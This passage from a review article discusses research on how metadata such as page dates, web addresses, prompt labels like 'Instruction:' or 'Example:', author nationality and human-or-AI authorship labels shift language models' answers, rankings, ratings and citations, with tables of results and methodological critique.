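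Most of the models mentioned the sites in their explanations, and when Chiang and Lee asked which site was more trustworthy, the models chose Wikipedia. They evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it. This is odd given the results for dates, because a careful reader checking whether a dental implant can regenerate enamel would probably care more about who published the page than about a four-year difference in age. But two pairs of sites are too few to settle how models treat named outlets in factual conflicts.

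The last test replaced the text with screenshots. One page had unstyled text, and the other had a designed layout with text of about the same size. With one-word answers, Claude 3 Haiku said "no" to 79.2% of questions when the "no" page had the better design and to 10.4% when the "yes" page did. The figures were 68.8% and 26.4% for Claude 3 Opus, and 96.8% and 66.4% for Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o's answers hardly changed, at 94.4% and 97.6%.

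Some of the design's effect on the Claude models probably came from their failure to read the plain page correctly. In its explanations, Haiku misread the plain page, attributed sentences from the other page to it, or altered its sentences so that they supported the opposite answer. Chiang and Lee found no explanation that mentioned the design. When they supplied the text along with the screenshots, the gap fell from 68.8 to 26.4 points for Haiku and from 42.4 to 7.2 for Opus.

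### A label on a single passage

Dates have much less influence when there is no conflict to settle. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, gave a model one Wikipedia passage at a time and asked it to extract a short answer. They changed either the passage's file format or a tag in its HTML. The tag gave a date before or after the end of the model's training data, or an invented address on Wikipedia or Twitter.

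The table covers passages that contained the answer to a question the model could also answer without help. "Changed" is the percentage of answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and "net" is the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Change to the passage | Mistral 7B: changed | Net | Llama 3.1 8B: changed | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date before end of training | 5.1 | −0.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
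| Date after end of training | 5.1 | −0.3 | 4.1 | +0.1 |
| Wikipedia address | 7.7 | +0.1 | 6.6 | +2.3 |
| Twitter address | 6.4 | +1.0 | 5.9 | +1.3 |
| Plain text to HTML | 13.0 | −5.6 | 15.5 | −8.2 |

Adding dates changed some answers but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy also stayed the same or rose slightly with both web addresses, including the Twitter one. Putting the passage in HTML did much more harm than any tag. The flip rates probably include some ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers sampled at a low temperature and report no repeated runs of unchanged passages.

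Yang, Wu and colleagues also tested remedies on a benchmark of the hardest cases, measuring the share of answers that metadata left unaffected. That share fell from 95.0% to 91.0% when they asked Qwen2.5-72B to write notes on the passage before answering. It was 87.5% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, against 96.5% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give the right answer both with and without the metadata changes worked better, raising the share from 94.0% to 99.7%. On passages from a different search engine and a different question set, it rose from 97.0% to 99.0%.

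### A hundred passages with invented dates

After a fast keyword search finds a hundred candidate passages, a language model may sort them by relevance before another model answers from them. This step is called reranking. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a date changes that order, using 129 queries from two standard collections of search queries and passages.

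The model first ranked the hundred passages without dates. The researchers then put a publication date in front of each one, giving newer dates to lower-ranked passages. The passage in 100th place got 1 January 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier than the one below, back to 1926 for the top passage. The model then ranked the dated passages in overlapping windows of ten, so a passage could climb a long way by rising in one window after another.

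The passage that ranked 60th in the first round now begins "Published on 1985/01/01." If it climbs to 8th in the second round and the other passages keep their relative order, it moves 52 places and the 52 passages it overtakes each drop one, so the average movement over the list is 1.04 places. The top ten, previously dated 1926 to 1935, loses the 1935 passage and gains the 1985 one, which raises its mean year by 5.

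The table gives the actual results, with the two collections separated by a slash. The last column comes from a separate test with pairs of passages:

| Model | Average movement (places) | Shift in mean year of top ten | Pairwise choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.6 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 3.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 / 2.3 | 1.3 / 1.9 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 1.4 | not tested |
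| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 / 5.3 | 3.9 / 4.8 | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 / 2.4 | 2.8 / 2.2 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.5 / 3.7 | 2.0 / 2.8 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.9 / 2.3 | 0.8 / 1.5 | 8.9% |

Larger models moved passages less than smaller models from the same company did. Individual passages could still move far, by up to 95 places with GPT-3.5-turbo.

In the pairwise test, Fang and colleagues asked the model to choose the more relevant of two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. The advantage of larger models was less consistent in this test. Among passages rated highly relevant, Llama 3 70B reversed 29.6% of its choices, compared with 23.7% for the 8B model.

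Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models favour newer text and that the date overrides other evidence of relevance. The second claim is too strong. A model that sorted purely by date would have reversed the list, moving passages by 50 places on average and making the top ten 90 years newer. The observed shifts in year are at most about a twentieth of those 90 years.

Even the first claim is less secure than it looks, because the study didn't measure how much the rankings change by chance. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved up into the top ten had to be newer. If the model had ignored the dates and ranked the passages slightly differently the second time, the top of the list would still have become newer and the bottom older. Fang and colleagues found this pattern. They tested the movements, the top-ten shifts and the reversals for significance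 against zero, but random changes would also put all these measures above zero.

The pairwise test has the same weakness, because the newer date always went to the passage the model had rejected. Two more runs would show how much of the effect is a preference for recent text. One would put the same date on every passage, and the other would put the newest dates at the top. If the model prefers recent text, it would stay closer to its original ranking in the second run.

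Some of the invented dates are also a problem because they are impossible as well as old. A model might reasonably distrust a passage about a modern product dated 1926, since the product did not exist then.

### When a newer page deserves more weight

A page's age is good evidence when the answer changes over time and the newer page reflects the change. For the question *Has the PantheraX project edited leopard genes?*, an old "no" and a new "yes" could both have been right when they were written. But an old "yes" and a new "no" can't both be right, because once the project has edited the genes, the answer stays "yes". The newer page either corrects an error or is wrong. For a question about what a particular implant can do, a later date helps only if someone has learned more in the meantime.

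Chiang and Lee leave open whether their models should have followed the newer page. Their results can't show that the models gave dates too much weight, because a yes/no answer doesn't show how confident the model is. Suppose that when two pages are equally convincing, the newer one is right 55% of the time. A reader who has to answer yes or no does best to side with the newer page every time. Swapping the dates would then reverse every answer, even though the date is weak evidence. To find out whether a model overweights dates, an experimenter would need pages that aren't equally convincing, or the model's probabilities.

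Whether a date should affect search results depends on whether age matters for the query. Yang, Wu and colleagues note that their questions are generally not time-sensitive, so a date should have made no difference. Fang and colleagues do not sort their queries by time-sensitivity. A dataset described in *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) could help, since it classifies questions by how often their answers change and whether that rate depends on the context. If dates moved passages as much for stable questions as for fast-changing ones, the case for a bias would be stronger.

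In some fields the older text is the right one. A lawyer who asks whether something was legal in 2015 needs the statute as it stood then, and the current version may lead to the wrong answer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on such legal questions, warns that a bias towards recent text can arise both when the system retrieves passages and when the model reasons about them.

A model can succeed on some benchmarks by picking the document with the latest date, without resolving the conflict between documents. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined two existing tests with dated documents and found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one. Their own benchmark adds newer pages that answer a slightly different question, and old claims that an unreliable site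 has republished under a new date. Such republication is realistic because, as Fang and colleagues note, website owners have long made trivial edits to reset the "last updated" line, since search engines reward fresh pages.

Oh and colleagues tested the effect of a page's collection date, which records when software fetched the page and should not affect the answer. They gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, each with its collection date and the time of its last edit, and asked about a particular day. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for as of 16 July 2025. The older version, from August 2024, lists the Columbus Blue Jackets. The newer one, from 8 July 2025, lists the Boston Bruins, which is the right answer.

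For each of 595 pages, the researchers labeled one version as collected on the day of the question and the other as collected the day after, then swapped the dates. Accuracy in five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points when the older version had the date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 77.1% to 28.3%, and it gave the outdated answer to most of the questions it no longer got right.

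The models seem to have matched the date in the question to a date beside a passage, even when it was the wrong kind of date. A preference for recent text can't explain this, because the older version had the earlier collection date. To check whether the models just preferred the earlier collection date, Oh and colleagues repeated the test with the day of the question and the day before as the collection dates, so that the matching date was the later one. Accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points.

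Telling the models not to select by collection date helped little. On 128 other pages, they still lost between 37.9 and 50.8 points with that instruction. Letting Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering reduced its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. On the Wikipedia pages, the effects were small for two leading commercial models of 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For systems built on weaker models, leaving collection dates out of the prompt would work better than explaining them.

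### "Reference:", "Instruction:" and "Example:"

The word in front of a passage can affect a model's answer as much as the passage's date. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) put a wrong answer, such as "Reference: The answer is (B)" followed by the text of option B, before each of 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They varied only the first word, keeping the same wrong option for each question, and counted how often the model chose that option.

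The first column gives accuracy when the prompt had no planted answer, and the others give the percentage of questions on which the model adopted it:

| Model | Accuracy without planted answer | No label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 72.4 | 95.6 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4 | 44.6 | 74.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0 | 61.0 | 81.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 32.0 |

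For GPT-5.5, "Reference:" raised adoption of the wrong answer slightly above the unlabelled rate, to 80.2%, and "Evidence:" left it about the same, at 71.6%. "Example:" had a much larger effect, cutting adoption by 61 points. GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:" on 421 questions, and the opposite never happened, so random instability can't explain the difference.

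A label doesn't need to suggest authority for a model to adopt the planted answer often. Llama 3 8B adopted it most often, in 88.4% of cases, after the made-up word "Zorple:". This fits the idea that models tend to use an answer they find in the prompt unless something indicates that it isn't meant for the present question. "Example:" does indicate this, and a person who read "Example: The answer is (B)" above an exam question might also take it as a sample of the format. "Instruction:" could likewise mean that the user wants B. These two words affect how the sentence should be read, so they are not irrelevant metadata in the strict sense, but they become a problem when a developer chooses one as decoration.

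Zhu and colleagues also put one label inside another. In that run, GPT-5.5 adopted the planted answer in 82.6% of cases with the label "Reference:" alone, but in 28.2% when the whole labelled sentence was inside an "Example:". The presence of the word "Reference" therefore does not fully explain the model's behavior.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced a bare statement of the answer with a sentence about what a background passage states, GPT-5.5 adopted the answer in 39.4% of cases under "Reference:", 39.2% under "Instruction:", 29.8% with no label and 23.2% under "Example:". The gap between the most and least effective words was 16 points, compared with 84 for the bare statement. The smaller gap is more relevant to RAG because most retrieved text is unlike a bare answer, though even the reworded text announced the answer outright, which real passages seldom do.

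The effect also varies by task. On arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, GPT-5.5 never adopted a misleading earlier solution. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 85.4% without a planted answer, yet it gave the planted answer to nearly every question under the label "Instruction:". Zhu and colleagues suggest that adoption is highest when the model can reuse the supplied answer directly, without doing a calculation. They recommend that anyone testing how well models use retrieved text publish the exact words around each passage and run the same passages under more than one label.

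## The author's nationality on political and health statements

A date or web address on a retrieved page can be evidence about a fact. An author's nationality is less useful for judging an opinion, such as a paragraph in favour of vaccine mandates, when the whole argument is on the page. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Germani and Spitale tested whether nationality still changes a model's agreement with a text. The detailed comparisons are in the preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025).

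The study used OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek Reasoner, the R1 model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The four models both wrote and rated the statements. Germani and Spitale asked each model for a paragraph giving its view of "the right position to hold" on each of 24 topics, and repeated each request 50 times, which produced 4,800 statements. The topics included masks, the origin of COVID-19, media freedom, climate policy and Taiwan's sovereignty.

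Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) and added a very short explanation. The prompt named the topic and, outside the blind condition, the supposed author. There were ten conditions:

- no author (the blind condition)
- "a person"
- a person from the US, from France or from China (three conditions)
- an unspecified language model
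- one of the four models by name and country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China" (four conditions)

Four raters, 4,800 statements and ten conditions make 192,000 ratings. The labels that named a human author were always false.

### Agreement in the blind condition

Without a label, the average rating was above 0.90 for every pairing of rater and writer, and mostly around 0.95 or higher. Models agreed with one another's statements almost as much as with their own, though o3-mini and Mistral rated their own slightly higher. Germani and Spitale conclude that it is premature to talk of national or ideological camps among language models.

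These figures are average ratings and don't measure how often two raters gave a text the same score. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, blurs this distinction when it describes the evaluations as showing over ninety percent agreement. The statements were also easy to agree with, since each was some model's idea of the right position. Because the blind ratings were so close to the maximum, a label could lower them much more than it could raise them.

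Taiwan was the main exception. DeepSeek gave its own statements on Taiwan's sovereignty an average of 0.92 but Grok 2's only 0.56.

### A Chinese author

All four models agreed less with the statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China". DeepSeek's average over all topics fell by 6.2 points on a 100-point scale, the largest fall of the four. The effect was much stronger in the group of topics on politics and international relations, which consists of Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza. The table gives the change from the blind condition in points, with the effect of the "language model" label beside it:

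| Rater | "A person from China", politics and international relations | Unspecified language model, all topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 | −0.5 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| o3-mini | −2.6 | +0.6 |

The topics differed greatly even within this group. DeepSeek's ratings fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on Gaza. Since the three topics had equal numbers of statements, their average change of −24.4 points implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan, from roughly 0.79 to 0.28. Taiwan and Ukraine, two of the 24 topics, therefore account for about half of DeepSeek's overall fall of 6.2 points. The press release mentions reductions of "up to 75 percent" on topics like Taiwan. The average reduction on Taiwan was nearer 65% of the blind rating, so the higher figure may describe a subset of the statements.

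Outside international relations, DeepSeek's ratings fell sharply on media freedom but not significantly on the other two information topics, health misinformation and social media regulation. Agreement also fell somewhat for statements on COVID-19 policies and public health, with no visible effect for environmental statements. On healthcare, statements attributed to American authors got the lowest ratings, especially when Grok 2 rated statements about the structure of the healthcare system.

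### The same statement under two labels

One statement, written by Grok 2, calls for recognizing Taiwan as a sovereign state on the grounds of democracy and self-determination. DeepSeek rated it 0.85 when the author was given as "a person". Its explanation included praise for the argument, with the reservation that it overlooked the complexities of the One-China policy. When the author was given as "a person from China", the rating was 0. The explanation for this rating was that a Chinese individual would be expected to follow the One-China principle and so should not support independence.

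The preprint prints these two ratings out of the statement's ten, and similar pairs for three other statements:

| Statement | Rater | "A person" | With nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a sovereign state | DeepSeek | 0.85 | 0.00 (China) |
| Russia's war on Ukraine deserves condemnation | DeepSeek | 0.95 | 0.15 (China) |
| The media should be independent | DeepSeek | 0.95 | 0.20 (China) |
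| Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 0.95 | 0.00 (US) |

Germani and Spitale picked these examples, so they may not be typical. An average fall of 23 points on Ukraine could come from a modest fall on every statement, or from a fall of 80 points on 29% of them and no change on the rest. The second would be much worse for someone whose text a model is rating. The averages don't show which happened, but the public dataset could.

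The models also rated each statement only once under each label, so run-to-run variation could account for some of the difference within any single pair of scores. It is unlikely to explain the pairs in the table, because the written reasons changed along with the scores.

Another Taiwan example is weaker evidence because it compares two similar statements, not the same statement under different labels. Grok 2 wrote both. DeepSeek gave 0.50 to the one with no label and 0 to the one that the prompt attributed to DeepSeek. Its reasoning does show a conflict between judging the argument and keeping to the Chinese government's position.

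### A language model as the author

Labelling a statement as a language model's work lowered the average rating by less than one point in three models and raised it by 0.6 in o3-mini. The label "a person" also slightly lowered the ratings in the same three models, so part of the fall came from having any label at all. These differences are too small to support much of the press release's claim that most of the models trusted humans more than other language models, or Spitale's comment in it about "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". The results concern agreement with opinions; other researchers have tested human and AI labels on literary texts.

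Labels that named a model had somewhat larger effects on particular topics. Mistral gave statements on the origin of COVID-19 an average score of 0.983 when the prompt named Mistral as the author, and about 0.945 to 0.948 when it named one of the other models. Grok 2 agreed less with political statements attributed to DeepSeek. But every label that named a model also named its country, so the experiment can't separate the effect of naming DeepSeek from the effect of naming China.

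Newer judges can change their scores in the opposite direction. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), GLM 5.1 scored answers about the international dispute over computer chips 7.0 points higher when it was shown that the model Sarvam M had written them, and Qwen3 32B scored them 5.2 points higher. The samples were small and the researchers made many comparisons, so the p-values of 0.02 and 0.04 are weak evidence.

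### Agreement with the text, or fit with the author

Germani and Spitale asked the models for agreement, not for a judgement of quality. The models' responses could be defended on the grounds that the speaker changes what a sentence means. For example, a call for "responsible regulation" of the media might reasonably mean something different when it comes from someone who lives under state censorship. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) starts from the premise that in politics "the speaker is part of the message", and has simulated voters read the same posts under the names of three Spanish party leaders and with no name.

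This could explain some of the smaller falls, on topics such as pandemic measures or public health surveillance, where a short paragraph can be read in several ways. It can't explain the Taiwan result, because a demand that other countries recognise Taiwan as a sovereign state means the same thing whoever makes it. The objection in DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person shouldn't hold that view, not that the author's meaning was unclear.

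The results don't look like a judgement about reliability either. If the models had treated nationality as evidence of bias or poor information, the effect should have been strong on the origin of COVID-19 and the comparison of American and Chinese vaccines, where a Chinese author might have a motive to mislead. The effect was weaker in the group containing those topics and largest on Taiwan, where a Chinese author who supports independence is arguing against the official line and has no obvious motive to do so insincerely.

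Germani and Spitale suggest that the pattern arises because the model infers the view it expects from the author, usually that of the author's government, and rates the text from that standpoint. This accounts for the ratings on Taiwan, Ukraine and media freedom, and for Grok 2's zero for an American who wants public healthcare. They don't attribute the pattern to xenophobia. A general dislike of Chinese authors fits the data poorly, because it would also have lowered the ratings on the environment and Gaza, and the American's zero is hard to explain as anti-Chinese bias.

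The prompt may have encouraged this reading. People seldom mention an author's nationality in a request unless it matters, so a model could take "written by a person from China" as a hint about how to do the task. If so, the same words might have less effect in a byline than in the instruction.

The experiment did not test statements that support Beijing's position, a comparison that would settle which explanation is right. All the statements came from models with similar views, so on the most affected topics, those attributed to Chinese authors nearly always departed from the Chinese government's line. A Chinese label should leave a pro-Beijing statement's rating unchanged or raise it if the expected-view explanation is right, but lower it if the models mark down Chinese authors as such.

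### Tests on newer models

All four models date from late 2024 or January 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the same labels on current models, although the tests of 2026 models in *Same Text, Different Filename* include a Chinese surname in a filename.

The study closest to a replication uses organisations instead of nationalities. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) argues that the Taiwan example suggests the fit between a source and a position matters. Loi also reports a preregistered study (one whose plan was public in advance) that supplies the missing comparison. Loi gave models two texts with opposite positions, attributed each text to two sources in turn, and asked how strong the argument was, which removes the objection about agreement.

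GPT-6 Sol's average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

| Argument about US AI policy | Attributed to CODEPINK (anti-war group) | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The national-security argument gained 0.28 from the College Republicans name, while the civil-rights argument lost 0.02. A general preference for College Republicans would have raised both about equally. The gap between sources also depended on the text for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in at least one German and one Swiss comparison each. GPT-4o's source gaps were small on every pair tested.

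Loi's study therefore shows that the effect doesn't depend on asking for agreement and has not disappeared with newer models. It doesn't show how large a nationality effect would be today. Because it has no blind condition, it also doesn't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered a rating or the other name raised it. Fit is probably not the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also treated two German groups differently although Loi had placed both on the same side of the debate.

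A mismatch between an argument and its supposed author can raise a rating as well as lower it. In an earlier, exploratory set of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for reforming Germany's limit on public debt 0.65 without a source and 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. Its stated reasoning was that if even Lindner wanted reform, the economic case must be serious. In another conversation, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 because the supposed author's party usually favours public spending. Loi considers the first inference potentially legitimate, since arguing against one's own side can harm the person who does it, but objects that the model had no stated rule for when a surprising source should count for or against an argument.

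Germani and Spitale couldn't say whether the expected views came from the text the models learned from or from post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour with instructions and feedback. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces models' preferences between countries mainly to post-training. It found these preferences even for invented countries. A Qwen model from China rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest, while Mistral put "Bretherland" first. A preference for China would be compatible with DeepSeek's low ratings for Chinese authors, because a model trained to favour Beijing's position could penalise Chinese authors more than others for departing from it.

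### The advice to users

Germani and Spitale advise users to leave the author out of the prompt, to run the rating both with and without the author, and to score against a fixed list of criteria. The press release also suggests checking the result with a second model.

Their blind condition in effect tests leaving the author out. Without a label, the models' ratings are high and similar, but they are not necessarily right, and the text itself can still reveal its author's nationality. Running the rating twice can detect a large effect such as DeepSeek's on Taiwan. Detecting gaps closer to the noise floor would take several runs of each version.

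Checking one model's rating against another's is less reliable when both models are given the same author label. All four models gave lower ratings when the author was labelled Chinese, so two of them could agree on a rating that the label had lowered in both. On international relations, o3-mini's ratings fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell a lot, so comparing the two would at least have exposed DeepSeek's drop.

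Germani and Spitale did not test rubrics, but a result in *Poli-Bias* (2026) suggests that rubrics might help. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared pairs of answers about international conflicts on five dimensions and had to support each score with quotations. Hiding the countries' names had only a minor effect on the scores. However, these were the countries discussed in the answers, not the nationalities of the answers' authors. There was also no comparison run without the rubric, so the small effect could just as well be due to the model.

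## Texts labelled as written by a human or by an AI

When Germani and Spitale attributed an opinion to an unspecified language model, the average rating changed by less than one point out of 100. The same kind of label had larger effects in experiments where models chose between two literary texts, rated health advice or decided which document to cite.

### One story in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same story in 99 styles. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of the versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had language models rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles. Judges compared Queneau's text with a model's text and chose the better match for the style, such as "Cockney" or "Science Fiction". The texts had no labels, true labels or swapped labels.

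In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote all the AI versions. In the second, 14 models each wrote a full set and judged everyone's, which produced 17,596 choices. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI-written text. The last column is the net shift towards whichever text had the human label, in percentage points:

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Exchanged labels | Net shift |
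|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's texts | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's texts | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |
| 14 models, texts by all 14 | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 | 25.8 |

The 34.3-point shift in the second row is the fair one to compare with people's, because those models judged the same texts as the people did. It was two and a half times as large as people's, and each of the 13 models shifted more than people did on average. However, none of the models is newer than the first half of 2025, and the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, shifted by far the most.

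The second experiment also measured how often a model chose a different text when the true labels on a pair were exchanged. This happened in 1,899 of 5,846 pairs, a flip rate of 32.5%. Combined with the net shift of 25.8 points, this means that about 29% of the choices moved towards the text labelled human and about 3% moved away from it. Because so few choices moved away, random instability can account for only a small part of the flips.

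The original labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Queneau is famous, and the effect of an AI label may depend on which model it names. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on models with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The shifts were of similar size, so Queneau's fame can't be the main cause.

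Because both labels were always present together, the experiment can't separate a bonus for the human label from a penalty for the AI label.

### The same feature praised and criticised

The models also wrote a short reason for each choice. In one case, GPT-4o Mini compared Queneau's Cockney version, which respells words to imitate the accent, with one by Llama 4 Maverick. With the true labels, it chose Queneau's text and praised the phonetic spellings and slang as a "vibrant and lively representation of Cockney speech". When the labels were swapped but the texts and their order stayed the same, it chose the other text and called Queneau's "overly exaggerated and difficult to follow".

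Cockney was among the styles where the labels had the largest effects. In the first experiment, models chose GPT-4's Cockney text in 9 of 39 comparisons when the labels were true and in 35 of 39 when the labels were swapped. There is no agreed standard for writing a dialect, so a judge can defend either choice.

The lipogram can be checked against a rule, because it must avoid the letter "e". Wright's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. Models still chose GPT-4's text in 23 of 36 comparisons when it was labelled as human, compared with 11 of 38 when it was labelled as AI. GPT-4o Mini's explanation for its choice wrongly stated that the text never used the letter. People chose GPT-4's text less often under the human label (6 of 33) than under the AI label (12 of 31), but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

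The lipogram shows that a label can do harm even when the rule is checkable. Language models read tokens, not letters, and often fail at spelling tasks. If a judge can't count the letters, the AI label is weak evidence that the text breaks the rule, because AI writers often break it.

To find out how common such reversals were, Haverals and Martin had three language models sort the arguments in all 5,846 pairs of explanations into six kinds, without showing them the authorship labels. They counted a reversal when an argument of the same kind favoured one text under the true labels and the other text after the exchange:

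| Kind of argument | Reversed, where it appeared in both explanations |
|---|---|
| Keeping to a formal rule | 30.1% |
| Words, spellings and sounds | about 30% |
| Fit with the genre | about 30% |
| Natural or forced voice | about 25% |
| Originality | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 9.0% |

For every kind of argument, at least 85% of the reversals favoured the text with the human label. At least one reversal appeared in 96% of the pairs where the choice changed, and in about 1% of those where it stayed the same. However, each model chose first and explained afterwards, so it would praise whichever text it had just chosen. The explanations show that the stated standards change along with the choice, but they can't show that a change of standards caused the choice.

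### Trust in health advice

A label might be more useful on health advice, where a reader without medical training can't check the content. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, took 150 health questions, each with one answer by human professionals and one by GPT-4o, and labelled the answers as either human or AI work. The trust score averages ratings from 1 to 5 for qualities such as credibility, reliability and clarity.

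Forty people rated 12 answers each, and nobody saw the same answer under both labels. Their average scores were:

| True author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Labelling an answer as human-written raised its rating by 0.13 points on average. People rated GPT-4o's answers 0.23 points higher than the professionals', so the true author had a larger effect than the label, in the opposite direction.

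All eight models that Sun and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also gave higher scores to answers labelled as human, and most of the differences were significant. The researchers chart the differences but do not state their sizes. All eight also rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals', which makes the label effect hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence. If a model rates AI answers as more trustworthy based on their text, there is no obvious reason for it to lower its score when an answer is labelled as AI-written.

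When Sun and colleagues replaced the author with a meaningless tag in the same position, the models' scores were closer to those for the human label than to those for the AI label. This suggests that the gap came mostly from a penalty for "AI". However, a meaningless tag is not quite a neutral baseline, since judges in other tests have ranked "unknown" below both "human" and "LLM".

### What attention can show about cause

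Sun and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes, which stopped more often on the label when the answer was labelled as written by a human, and more often on the answer when it was labelled as written by an AI. The researchers suggest that people examined the answer more closely when the label gave them less reason to trust it.

As a comparable measure for models, the researchers used the attention weights of six open models. An attention weight determines how much a model draws from one token when it computes its output at another. The researchers took the last layer's weights at the point where a model was about to write a rating, and averaged them over the tokens of the label and over those of the answer. The label received more attention per token than the answer in every model, and a "human" label received more than an "AI" label.

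A short label can receive more attention per token than a long answer, even when it receives less attention in total. If a 10-token label receives 5% of the attention and a 300-token answer receives 60%, the label gets 0.5% per token and the answer gets 0.2%.

The larger problem is that an attention weight shows how much information a model takes from a token, but not how it uses that information. The meaningless tag often drew the most attention of the three labels, yet it didn't reduce trust as the AI label did. The last layer's weights are also incomplete evidence, because the label came before the answer in the prompt and earlier layers could already have carried information from it into the answer's tokens.

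Swapping the labels is an intervention, so it shows that the label causes the change in rating. To find out how this happens inside the model, researchers would have to block a suspected mechanism and see whether the effect disappears, as Kukreja and colleagues did when they stopped certain attention heads from reading an irrelevant sentence. Sun and colleagues didn't do this, and they describe attention as a correlate of the label effect rather than an explanation.

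Their measure of uncertainty has a similar limit. They took the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings and calculated the entropy,

E = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

which is zero when the model is certain of one rating and highest when all five are equally likely. Entropy was higher under the AI label. But suppose a model gives a 95% probability to a rating of 4 and 5% to a rating of 3. If the AI label changes these to 75% and 25%, the expected rating falls by 0.2 and the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.56. The extra uncertainty may just be the same loss of trust measured in a different way.

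### Which documents a model cites

Labels can also affect which documents a model cites for an answer. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave three models questions, each with a list of retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. They told the models to answer the question and cite only documents that contained the answer, so a document's author was irrelevant.

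In the cleanest version of the test, people had written all the documents and only the tags changed. The right document was tagged as an LLM's work and the others as human work, or the reverse. The table gives the results for 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. In each cell, the first percentage is for the LLM tag on the right document and the second is for the human tag:

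| Model | Questions with the right document cited | Citations that were right | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71.8 → 77.2 | 44.8 → 52.3 | 77.2 → 78.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 → 77.6 | 45.7 → 57.4 | 78.4 → 80.8 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6 → 74.0 | 65.8 → 69.1 | 79.4 → 78.4 |

Both citation measures improved for every model when the correct document had the human tag. Similar tests with a second set of questions, and with documents that Llama 3 had rewritten, gave gains of 3 to 18 points. Abolghasemi and colleagues found no consistent pattern when every document had the same tag, so the effect seems to depend on the documents having different tags.

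The tags hardly affected whether the answers were correct, but they changed which documents the models credited. Those changes in credit matter to publishers who depend on citations and to readers who want to check a claim. The effect might be larger in ordinary searches, where several documents often contain the answer and the model has to choose among them. All three models are now old, and GPT-4, the strongest of them, had the smallest bias.

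### A test in which people moved more than models

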